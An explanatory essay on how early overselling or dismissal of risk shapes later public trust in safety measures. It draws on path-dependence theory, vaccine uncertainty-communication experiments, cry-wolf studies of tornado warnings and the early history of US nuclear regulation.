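# How early overselling or dismissal of risk affects later public acceptance of safety measures, from nuclear power and vaccines to AI

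## What overselling, dismissal, trust and path dependence mean

Many measures that protect the public work only if people accept them. People have to turn up for a vaccination, live near a power station or obey an evacuation order, and most of them cannot check the science behind the request, so they rely on whoever makes it. Suppose a health ministry declares a food perfectly safe, some people who eat it die, and five years later the ministry recommends a new vaccine. Or suppose it warned of a deadly epidemic that never came, and now recommends a vaccine for the next one. Would the earlier statement make people less willing to accept the vaccine, and for how long? Social scientists and historians have asked versions of this question about nuclear power, food, fluoridated water and vaccines. It now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies, critics and governments are describing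 or denying dangers before anyone can settle who is right.

### Claims about risk

To *oversell* a risk is to present it as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence at the time supports. To *dismiss* a risk is to claim that it is absent or negligible when the evidence at the time does not support that. Neither term depends on later events or the speaker's motive, so an official who sincerely repeats a bad briefing can oversell a risk as badly as one who exaggerates for effect. A *safety measure* is a rule, device, institution or public health programme meant to reduce harm. Some safety measures, such as vaccines, carry small risks of their own, which the people promoting them can also dismiss.

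Outcomes are a poor guide to whether someone oversold a risk. If good data put the chance of a flood at one in ten, a forecaster who reports that chance is not exaggerating, even though no flood will come nine times out of ten. A colleague who calls the flood certain on the same data is exaggerating whether or not it comes.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets get stuck with bad technologies. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that buyers of home video recorders settled on VHS when nobody knew that its rival, Beta, would turn out better, though they reject this as history. The choice would later look like a mistake and be expensive to undo, but it would not have been a mistake given what was known at the time. They call a choice a real error only if someone could have known better and had a feasible way to act on that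 knowledge. The same standard fits claims about risk. Showing that someone oversold or dismissed a danger requires a record of what they knew or could have found out at the time, because hindsight alone cannot establish it.

The public, however, mostly sees the claim and the outcome, which combine in four ways.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: the risk is high** | The warning proves right. | Apparent false alarm. The speaker oversold the risk, or gave a fair warning of something unlikely, or gave a warning that people heeded in time. |
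| **Claim: the risk is low** | The assurance fails. The speaker dismissed the risk, or made a fair estimate and met with bad luck. | The assurance holds. The speaker judged well, or dismissed a real risk and got away with it. |

If people judge by outcome alone, a careful forecaster can lose credibility and a reckless optimist can keep it. How heavily people punish each kind of wrong forecast is a question for experiments. Two ideas from psychology are relevant. The *cry-wolf effect* is that people respond less to warnings after the events predicted by earlier warnings didn't happen. The *asymmetry principle* is Paul Slovic's claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

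### Trust and legitimacy

*Trust* here means willingness to rely on a source or institution whose claims one cannot check. According to *Public perception of risk*, people rely on others both to control a risk and to tell them how large it is. If an electricity company runs a reactor and also tells the neighbours that the reactor is safe, a failure in either role gives them a reason to doubt the company in the other.

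Organisational researchers break trust down further. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, set out a widely used scheme in which people judge a party's ability, its benevolence (whether it wishes them well) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles they accept). Later work added predictability. The scheme helps distinguish the kinds of damage that false claims about risk can do. An honest forecast that proves wrong counts against the forecaster's ability. A reassurance found to rest on concealed data counts against integrity, and hiring better scientists would not obviously repair that.

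Trust also comes in degrees, and people trust someone to do something in particular. Toreini and colleagues argue that "A trusts B" is too crude, and that it is more useful to say "A trusts B to do X when Z holds". They also discuss the sociologist Brian Wynne's idea of "as if" trust, in which people who depend on expert institutions and have no alternative may behave as if they trusted them while keeping their doubts. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence of trust. For example, a family may drink tap water while having a low opinion of the waterworks or no opinion at all.

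*Legitimacy* is people's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide, even when it decides against them. It can persist despite considerable distrust. A driver may think the council's engineers got a speed limit wrong and still accept that setting it is the council's job. People can also believe an expert body's figures but deny that experts should settle the matter.

### Path dependence

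*Path dependence* is a process in which early events make some later options much harder to reach, and the difficulty reinforces itself. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers have no preference for the left or the right side of the road. At first they drive on both. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, other drivers choose it too, until everyone uses that side. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. By then, small inducements to individual drivers would no longer change anything.

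Arthur then built a model in which buyers choose, one at a time and in random order, between technologies A and B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. For a buyer who leans towards A, the payoffs are

- technology A: *a* + *r* × (number of earlier buyers of A)
- technology B: *b* + *r* × (number of earlier buyers of B)

where *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is what each earlier purchase adds. If *r* is positive (economists speak of increasing returns), this buyer deserts A once B's lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. With a natural advantage of 10 for A and *r* equal to 1, a lead of eleven buyers is enough. Those who lean towards B were going to buy B anyway, so from that point everyone does, and the lead can only grow. If *r* is negative, because popularity makes a technology dearer, a long lead for A sends even A's friends to B. The lead shrinks again, and the market settles at a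 predictable split whatever the order of arrival. The early accidents have averaged out. In the published version of the work, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that expectations about what later adopters will choose can make the lock-in worse.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies this argument to politics. He uses the term narrowly, for processes in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave, and he thinks politics is especially prone to them. Laws bind people who never agreed to them, and those in power can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. Results are also harder to judge than those of an ordinary purchase, since a citizen can hardly tell whether a regulator prevented an accident or none would have happened anyway. Pierson argues that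 people therefore fit news into the "mental maps" they already have and filter out much of what doesn't confirm them. This is the most relevant part of his theory for risk communication, because it gives a reason why an early bad impression might outlast the facts that caused it.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable lock-in is common. They argue that when a better option exists, someone can profit by organising the switch. Pierson answers that this works poorly outside markets, since nobody can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital for it. His argument seems stronger for public trust, because people who stop trusting a health ministry have no rival ministry to turn to, though independent scientists and journalists do some of the same work.

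The sociologist James Mahoney, as quoted in the philosopher Daniel Little's *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), requires more than rising costs for path dependence. The outcome must be highly sensitive to early events, prior conditions must not explain those events, and inertia must then take over. The second requirement is a problem for claims about risk. For example, a government may issue false assurances because it is secretive, and its people may have long distrusted it. In that case, an honest statement might have met the same resistance.

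Page (2005) points out in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that history can matter at every moment and still not matter in the long run. A poll taken a year after a scandal may show that trust fell, but it cannot show that trust settled at a lower level than it would otherwise have reached.

Page also corrects a common reading of Pierson's favourite illustration, an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws have great influence because the first raises its colour's share from a half to two thirds, while a draw from an urn of a hundred balls changes the share by less than one percentage point. But the chance of drawing red next depends only on how many balls of each colour are in the urn, not on the order in which they were added. If trust worked the same way, an institution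 with five bad calls and fifty good ones would be trusted equally whether the bad calls came first or last. The view that a first false claim affects how people interpret everything after it goes further than the urn supports and needs separate evidence.

Several findings would count against path dependence in a given case:

- places that heard different early claims end up with much the same acceptance of the later measure;
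- trust falls after a failed claim and then recovers, as a market does under diminishing returns;
- a government reverses course cheaply when it tries;
- conditions older than the claim account for both the claim and the resistance.

Such tests are hard to run on history. *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (Vergne and Durand, 2010) criticizes scholars for leaving unclear how to support a claim of path dependence empirically.

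Lock-in can also have causes unrelated to what anyone said. The economic-history article *Path dependence* reports that new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another. A country may likewise stay with one reactor design, or with no reactors, because of the equipment and skills it has already paid for.

### Four ways an early claim could limit later choices

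**Broken expectation** is the loss of trust that follows when events contradict a confident claim. British ministers vouched for the safety of beef in 1990, and in 1996 the government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. This is what Mahoney calls a reactive sequence, in which one event provokes the next, and the distrust it produces need not last. It becomes path dependence in Pierson's narrower sense only if something sustains the distrust, such as a habit of judging each new official statement by the old one.

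A **self-binding assurance** is a promise of safety so complete that adopting a new precaution would look like admitting the promise was false. Japanese utilities that had told towns near their reactors that a severe accident could not happen found it awkward to prepare for one. Such an assurance constrains the institution that gave it, even if the public never stops trusting that institution. Each repetition makes it more embarrassing to retreat, and the damage can build up for decades before an accident reveals it.

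**Inherited distrust** passes from the institution or technology that earned it to a successor or to a different one. European opponents of genetically modified crops could point to mad cow disease as a reason to disbelieve official assurances about food. An institution that inherits distrust may have done nothing wrong, and being accurate may not help it much.

**Polarisation** means that views on a risk divide by political or social group, so that new evidence changes few minds. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans came to differ sharply in their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine.

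*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) suggests how arbitrary this sorting can be. It reports two online studies with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans, using political and cultural statements on which people had few settled views. Participants were randomly assigned to ten "worlds". In eight of them, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement; in the other two, they could not. In the simpler study, with 2,271 people and 20 statements, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without that information. In the other eight they split, and 13 of the 20 statements appealed more to Democrats in some worlds and more to Republicans in others. The lean of the first ten people to answer predicted the lean of everyone after them (a correlation of 0.67) far better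 than the opinions of people who had seen no party cues did (0.18).

The study used unfamiliar statements in a short survey, with no news coverage or campaigning, and Macy and colleagues found that a statement's own appeal to one party could still influence the result. It therefore demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often real disputes over risk could have gone either way at the start. It does suggest that even an accurate warning could cause polarisation if the first people to repeat it all came from one party.

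### Questions to put to each case

Because the four pathways are easy to read into a story after the event, the same questions have to go to every case:

1. What did officials, companies or critics claim, and what did the evidence of the time support?
2. What then happened?
3. Which later safety measure met resistance, and from whom?
4. Which rival causes explain that resistance as well: cost, accidents, a general decline of trust, or politics?

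The last question matters most because acceptance can fall for reasons other than early overselling or dismissal. Utilities may stop ordering reactors because construction costs doubled, and an accident can frighten people who never heard the assurance it disproved. A general decline in trust is the hardest alternative explanation to separate. A committee of the British House of Lords spoke in 2000 of a crisis of trust in science, which Toreini and colleagues link to a series of controversies, including mad cow disease and the MMR vaccine. If they are right, the general decline resulted partly from particular failures, and treating it as a separate explanation from any one of them would count the same thing twice.

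The choice of cases can mislead as much as their interpretation. Suppose officials oversold a hundred risks over fifty years and faced lasting distrust over ten of them. Inquiries, books and lawsuits would concentrate on those ten. A researcher who studied only those cases would find that lasting distrust followed overselling every time, when it did so in only one case in ten. Researchers can guard against this by choosing some cases for what people claimed about the risk, regardless of what happened afterward. Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and the year 2000 computer bug all drew early, prominent warnings, and none has become a well-known example of ruined trust.

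## Experiments on broken assurances and false alarms

### Is trust easier to destroy than to create?

The asymmetry principle comes from research on nuclear energy. Paul Slovic asked people how much various good and bad events would change their trust, and the bad events had a much greater effect. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that fights over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that "systematically destroy trust", rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. If he is right, an agency cannot make up for one bad year with one good one, and any institution that manages a hazard for long enough is likely to lose trust, because something will eventually go wrong.

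Slovic's participants reported how they expected to react, which may differ from how people do react. The principle also doesn't account for differences in how much people already trust an industry. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, examined the role of existing trust in two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries. Both the kind of news and people's existing trust mattered. People who distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In the first survey, they also rated good news as less positive than trusting people did, and they found bad news more informative than good news. Cvetkovich and colleagues concluded that trust tends to persist. They suggested that it depends partly on whether people think an industry's managers share their values, a belief that a single news item may do little to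 change.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate two explanations of Slovic's result. Bad news may be more informative than good news, or most people in these surveys may have already disliked the technology and welcomed news that agreed with them. In their survey of 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against genetically modified food, bad events again affected trust more than good ones. But people with clear views for or against it mostly read events as confirming what they already thought. Bad news still had the greater effect only among people in the middle.

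This supports Pierson's argument that people fit news into their existing mental maps. It also suggests that a failed assurance does the most harm early in a dispute, while many people are undecided. But neither team could show where the initial attitudes came from. A person who distrusted the nuclear industry in 2002 might have been reacting to a false promise from decades before, or might have disliked large companies all along.

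### How asymmetry can arise without bias

A perfectly rational person could behave as the asymmetry principle describes, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. The behavior is therefore not necessarily a flaw in human psychology.

Suppose people think there is a probability of 0.8 that an agency is careful and 0.2 that it is over-reassuring. When a careful agency declares something safe, the probability of harm in any one year is 0.02. When an over-reassuring agency does so, the probability is 0.20. Harm occurs in the first year. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the agency is careful:

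(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.016 / 0.056 ≈ 0.29

If the year had passed without harm, belief in the agency would have risen by 3 percentage points to 0.83 under the same formula, compared with the 51-point fall after a bad year.

After the harm, it takes twelve harmless years for belief that the agency is careful to return to its old level. Before the harm, the odds that the agency was careful were 4 to 1. Harm is ten times as likely under an over-reassuring agency, so the odds fall to 0.4 to 1 and must rise tenfold to recover. Each harmless year multiplies them by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225. Eleven such years multiply the odds by about 9.3, and twelve by about 11.4.

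The asymmetry between losing and regaining trust results entirely from the rarity of harm. Even an agency that over-reassures the public has no accident in most years, so a year without one is weak evidence that an agency's assurances are sound. The loss of trust is also justified. Anyone who thinks an agency should regain trust as quickly as possible has to explain why people should trust it more than the evidence warrants.

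However, this is not yet path dependence, because the order of the years makes no difference, as with the urn in Page's example. People end up with the same belief whether one harmful year comes before twelve quiet ones or after them. Order starts to matter if people who have lost faith stop counting the good years, as the distrustful people in Cvetkovich and colleagues' surveys partly did. If they ignored every second quiet year, recovery would take about twice as long.

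### Assurances that fail within the experiment

To test whether overconfident claims reduce trust, researchers have to present such a claim, contradict it, and compare the effect with that of a more careful claim. Several teams did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, using imaginary vaccines.

For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. They ran the experiment in November 2020, before effectiveness figures for the real vaccines were widely known. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two versions of the announcement. In one, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was "60% effective", said there was "a very good chance" it would work for the listener, and promised that it would significantly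 reduce infections and allow the government to lift restrictions. In the other, the representative said the vaccine was "between 50% and 70% effective", explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that there might be things "we don't know yet", and said the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

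Immediately after the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After they learned the 40% figure, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version. The gap in trust between the groups was 0.34 standard deviations (d = 0.34). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had heard the range would be the more trusting about 60% of the time.

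Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further after the confident version, though the final gap between the groups was smaller (d = 0.20) and might have been due to chance. The disappointing news itself had a much larger effect than the wording of the announcement, so most of the decline occurred even with careful wording.

The new figure of 40% was also outside the careful version's range, so both groups had heard something that turned out to be wrong. People seem to have forgiven the representative who admitted that the data were limited. Batteux and colleagues changed the range, the explanation, the hedged language and the promise about restrictions all at once, so it is hard to say which of these helped. The confident version was also a fairly mild overstatement. A promise that nothing can go wrong might do more damage when it fails, but this experiment did not test one.

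In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2024) isolated the effect of giving a range with an estimate. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in the UK an estimate of either how effective a vaccine was or how often it caused serious side effects. One group saw only the central estimate, a second also saw a range around it, and a third saw the range and an explanation of why the estimate could not be exact. Later in the survey, participants read an update, supposedly based on a few months of use, that fell at the pessimistic end of the range. The estimated rate of serious side effects, for example, rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

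Giving a range instead of a single figure did not make people less willing to have the vaccine at first. The only negative effect was a small drop in perceived safety, 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, among people who also read an explanation of the side-effect range, which mentioned that side effects might appear later. After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure. The update on side effects produced a difference in the same direction, but it was not quite statistically significant. Ranges did little to protect people's opinion of how safe or effective the vaccine was.

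Stedtnitz and colleagues also asked whether the update was worse than expected. People who had seen a range more often said it was about what they had expected. This fits the broken-expectation explanation, since a range that includes the bad outcome makes that outcome less surprising. On side effects, 36% of those who had seen only the single figure also said the update was as expected, perhaps because 2 in 10,000 and 6 in 10,000 both sounded tiny. A threefold error may do little harm if people barely notice it. The researchers asked about trust in vaccine manufacturers only at the start of the survey, so the experiment does not show whether the bad news changed that trust.

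Of these experiments, *When evidence changes* (2024), by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, comes closest to testing the dismissal of a risk. They had 800 people read a health authority's statement that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no doubt. A second said the finding was uncertain without giving a reason. The third attributed the uncertainty to imprecise data, and the fourth to incomplete tracking of patients. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty beforehand, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do any harm.

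Careful speakers had a modest advantage in all three experiments, but only after bad news. An official who expects to leave office before any bad news arrives therefore has less reason to be careful.

### What candour costs

The careful speaker in those experiments admitted not knowing something, which is easier than admitting a known drawback. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of admitting drawbacks in experiments with more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark. Some participants read an open description of a vaccine, either favourable or unfavourable. An unfavourable description might state that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. Other participants read vague reassurance, such as that the side effects were "acceptable".

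Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to have the vaccine, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argued that authorities can still discuss hesitancy with people when it is based on real drawbacks, and that openness secures the trust authorities will need in the next crisis. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes beyond the experiments, which did not follow participants into another crisis.

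Candour about bad news can do immediate harm, but admitting uncertainty before anything has gone wrong does not seem to reduce trust overall, though officials often assume it does. The best summary of the evidence is *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026), in which Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies comparing sources that stated uncertainty with sources that did not. They found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had null results, and the overall finding was the same when they kept only the seven studies without major flaws in method.

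This is compatible with the vaccine experiments, where stating uncertainty helped, because Batteux and colleagues also found no difference in trust until the announcement proved wrong. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that most research in this field measures reactions only once, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a forecast fails. An average across such studies is good evidence that admitting uncertainty does little damage to trust, but weak evidence about whether it protects trust later.

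The effect of communicating uncertainty depends somewhat on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (d = 0.09). Reporting disagreement among experts (d = −0.12) or technical uncertainty such as margins of error (d = −0.15) slightly worsened attitudes but did not affect credibility. These effects are smaller than the one Batteux and colleagues found after a broken assurance.

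People also seem to judge a statistic separately from its source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 10,519 people in which putting a range around COVID-19 statistics slightly reduced trust in the figures but not in their source. Vague wording is riskier than a range. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a Spanish experiment about an imaginary flu outbreak in which expressions of uncertainty lowered trust in the health ministry, even when the ministry added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks. The paper also cites evidence that telling people in advance that guidance will change as scientists learn more can protect experts' credibility when it does change.

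Averages may also hide opposite reactions. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reported two experiments, one with about 600 people on COVID-19 vaccines and one with 1,001 on extreme weather. In the first, participants in the United States rated how safe they thought the vaccines were, then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence agreed with what people already believed and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. The pattern held for extreme weather and for people on both sides of each issue, and the researchers saw no sign that stating uncertainty drove the two sides further apart.

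A health agency that calls a vaccine safe will please its supporters by sounding certain, but admitting what it doesn't know works better with doubters. If the agency listens mainly to its supporters, it has an incentive to overclaim to doubters, whose trust it most needs to win.

### From minutes to decades

The main question about nuclear power or vaccines is whether one generation's false assurance makes the next generation refuse a safety measure. The experimental results are far from answering it.

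Participants saw the claim and its contradiction within one survey. Batteux and colleagues point out that, over a real delay, people may forget the claim and never notice the contradiction, which would make the effect smaller than in the experiment. They add that news coverage can keep a contradiction in view, which would make the effect larger. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly communicating uncertainty over time affects trust.

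Most of the studies that Dries and colleagues combined in 2026 also used invented situations, with no real communicator and nothing real at stake. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries said it was plausible that more openness could have prevented some of the distrust during the pandemic. But she would not infer this from her own vaccine experiment, which she called "just an online study with a very artificial setup". Her participants were mostly young and educated.

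A more important limitation for understanding inherited distrust is that the three two-stage experiments measured reactions only to the speaker or the vaccine in question. None tested how participants would respond to a different safety measure, or to the same request from a new institution. They therefore support only the idea that people can lose some trust in a source when its overconfident claim proves wrong. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether that loss lasts or spreads.

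### False alarms

The cry-wolf effect concerns the opposite case, in which the warning comes and the harm does not. Suppose, again for illustration, that a forecaster issues ten independent warnings, each of an event with a 10% chance of happening. The probability that all ten pass without harm is about 35%, so an honest forecaster can easily look like an alarmist. If the true chance each time were only 1%, that probability would be about 90%. Ten quiet outcomes are therefore about 2.6 times as likely if the forecaster exaggerated tenfold as if the forecaster was honest. A listener who began with even odds between the two should now put the probability of exaggeration at 72%, which leaves plenty of room for doubt. If the forecaster had called each event certain, the first quiet outcome would have been enough to prove the claim wrong.

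In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They had a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, which sometimes recommended salt on nights that did not freeze. Participants who received more of these false alarms followed the advice less. Giving participants the probability of freezing improved compliance, but slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve it. This makes sense, because people who are given a probability can expect some warnings to be false alarms.

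Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. About three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed casualties from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher proportion of false alarms, even after allowing for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and for how early the warning came. Their data did not show how the victims responded, so people in those areas may have ignored warnings, or the areas may have differed in some way that the analysis missed.

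*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports 804 telephone interviews conducted between 2008 and 2010 with households in counties that had had a tornado or a warning, usually within the previous few weeks. People in counties with a higher actual proportion of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. However, this proportion did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. If false alarms made people complacent, they apparently did so without people knowing accurately how common they were. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and women and older people were overrepresented, so the result needs support from other work.

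Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, often adding that forecasters had had good reason to warn. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. This second group tended to think false alarms were more common. The answers bear on the difference between honest and oversold warnings because people can disagree about whether the same warning was reasonable caution or deception when the predicted event doesn't happen.

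Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. People who thought a higher proportion of local warnings were false alarms were more likely to say they had taken protective action, with the odds rising by just under 1% for each extra percentage point. The study surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched their answers to official records for their counties. On average, respondents thought that 39% of local warnings were false alarms. The true average was about 87%, and around three in ten respondents lived in a county where every warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. As in Trainor and colleagues' study, the perceived and actual proportions were unrelated. Unlike in that study, the actual proportion did not predict whether people had taken protective action.

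That last finding probably does not mean that false alarms make people more careful. Cautious people may instead perceive more false alarms, because someone who spends an hour in the bathroom with the children at every warning has more reason to remember that no tornado came. Another survey that Lim and colleagues cite found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, so even the direction of the relationship is unsettled.

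Their respondents' feelings suggest why the cry-wolf effect might be weak for tornadoes. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. About 58% agreed that they would then be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% also said they would be more critical of them. A tornado warning is easy to obey and the danger is familiar. The average respondent's county had had about 13 warnings in five years, enough for people to learn that most pass without harm. An epidemic alarm may come once in a generation, and officials may ask people to accept an injection or close their businesses. People would have far less experience to help them judge the alarm, and more to resent if the harm never came.

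Forecasters who issue fewer warnings to protect their credibility risk missing more tornadoes. In 2015 research that both tornado surveys discuss, Ripberger and colleagues linked missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, to lower trust in the National Weather Service. As American forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms after 2012, the proportion of false alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes they warned about and the time people had to reach shelter.

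## Nuclear power in the United States, 1954 to 2026

American officials told the public for two decades that nuclear reactors were safe before a serious accident tested the claim, and pollsters have tracked opinion for almost half a century since. The case therefore covers the long delays missing from the experiments. It can also be used to test whether distrust of an agency passes to its successors, because in 1974 Congress broke up the agency that had made most of the early claims.

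### One agency, two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to control nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010) argue in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that one agency could not do both, and that the AEC damaged its credibility on safety by putting weapons and promotion first. They were historians for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so they had some reason to contrast the two agencies. But the AEC's own statements and decisions provide evidence for their view. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities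 start building a new type of reactor near Detroit despite reservations from its own panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

The most famous promise of the period came in a 1954 speech to science writers, when the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". His defenders have argued that he meant fusion, which the AEC was then researching in secret, and not fission, the process used in reactors. Thomas Wellock reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he repeated the forecast. When he disclosed the fusion programme a year later, he called fusion power a very distant prospect.

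So Strauss probably did mean fission. But he told his audience that he was speaking for himself, because a serious government body should not make predictions. The electricity industry rejected the phrase, and one utility president called it "a myth". Strauss oversold a benefit rather than dismissing a danger, and probably few people ever counted on free electricity. The phrase seems to have done its harm later, when critics used it as a catchphrase.

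### Trust the experts

In a talk included in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Wellock divides the industry's and regulators' efforts to win public trust into three periods: "trust the experts" until 1970, "trust the numbers" until 1979, and "earning trust" since then. In the first period, publicity campaigns stressed that reactor designs prevented most accidents and contained the rest.

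The AEC's early record was more candid about risk than those campaigns suggest. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes WASH-740, a report the AEC published in 1957, in which Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated how much harm an accident could do. If a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, 3,400 people could die and property damage could reach $7 billion. The AEC asked experts how likely this was and settled on about one chance in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

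Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 for years. In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update, expecting better news, but the new estimates of harm were worse because reactors had grown. To put those estimates in perspective, the AEC tried to calculate how likely a major accident was. Reactors had so little operating history that one contractor could say only that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that upper limit, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two a year. A second method gave probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. Even the closest figures from the two methods differed by a factor of 200,000. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless. The AEC did not publish the update, and it continued to vouch for reactor safety without telling the public that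 it could not reliably estimate the risk.

Until the mid-1960s, experts could at least cite the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, as grounds for their assurances of safety. In 1966, the advisory committee reviewed permit applications for two large plants, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, and realised that a melting core in a reactor of that size might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment as well. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that experts, who had believed even the worst accident would release nothing, now had to argue that a disaster was possible but too unlikely to worry about. The earlier assurance may have been an honest mistake, but repeating it after 1966 was harder to excuse.

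Some committee members wanted stronger containment. General Electric, which built reactors, proposed instead to make the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. An AEC task force endorsed this approach, and the AEC moved research money from studying molten cores to testing emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, said research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". This claim is close to a self-binding assurance, since studying a meltdown would have implied that one could happen.

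Claims about reactor shutdown systems went even further beyond the evidence. General Electric estimated a chance of less than one in 400 trillion that these systems would fail when needed after a routine disturbance. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense" to his superiors but not in public.

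The decision to rely on emergency cooling made doubts about that cooling more damaging. According to a later NRC history, work on a test reactor in Idaho raised questions about whether the cooling would be adequate and led to controversial hearings, which opened in January 1972. Critics accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and even members of the congressional committee that had long protected the agency talked of breaking it up.

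### Trust the numbers

In March 1972 the AEC asked an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate how likely a major accident was. His team used fault trees, diagrams that start from a disaster and work back through every combination of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, because a single fault can disable both. An analyst who misses the shared supply will underestimate that chance by a factor of 11. Before the study began, Hanauer worried about attempting it "till we really know how".

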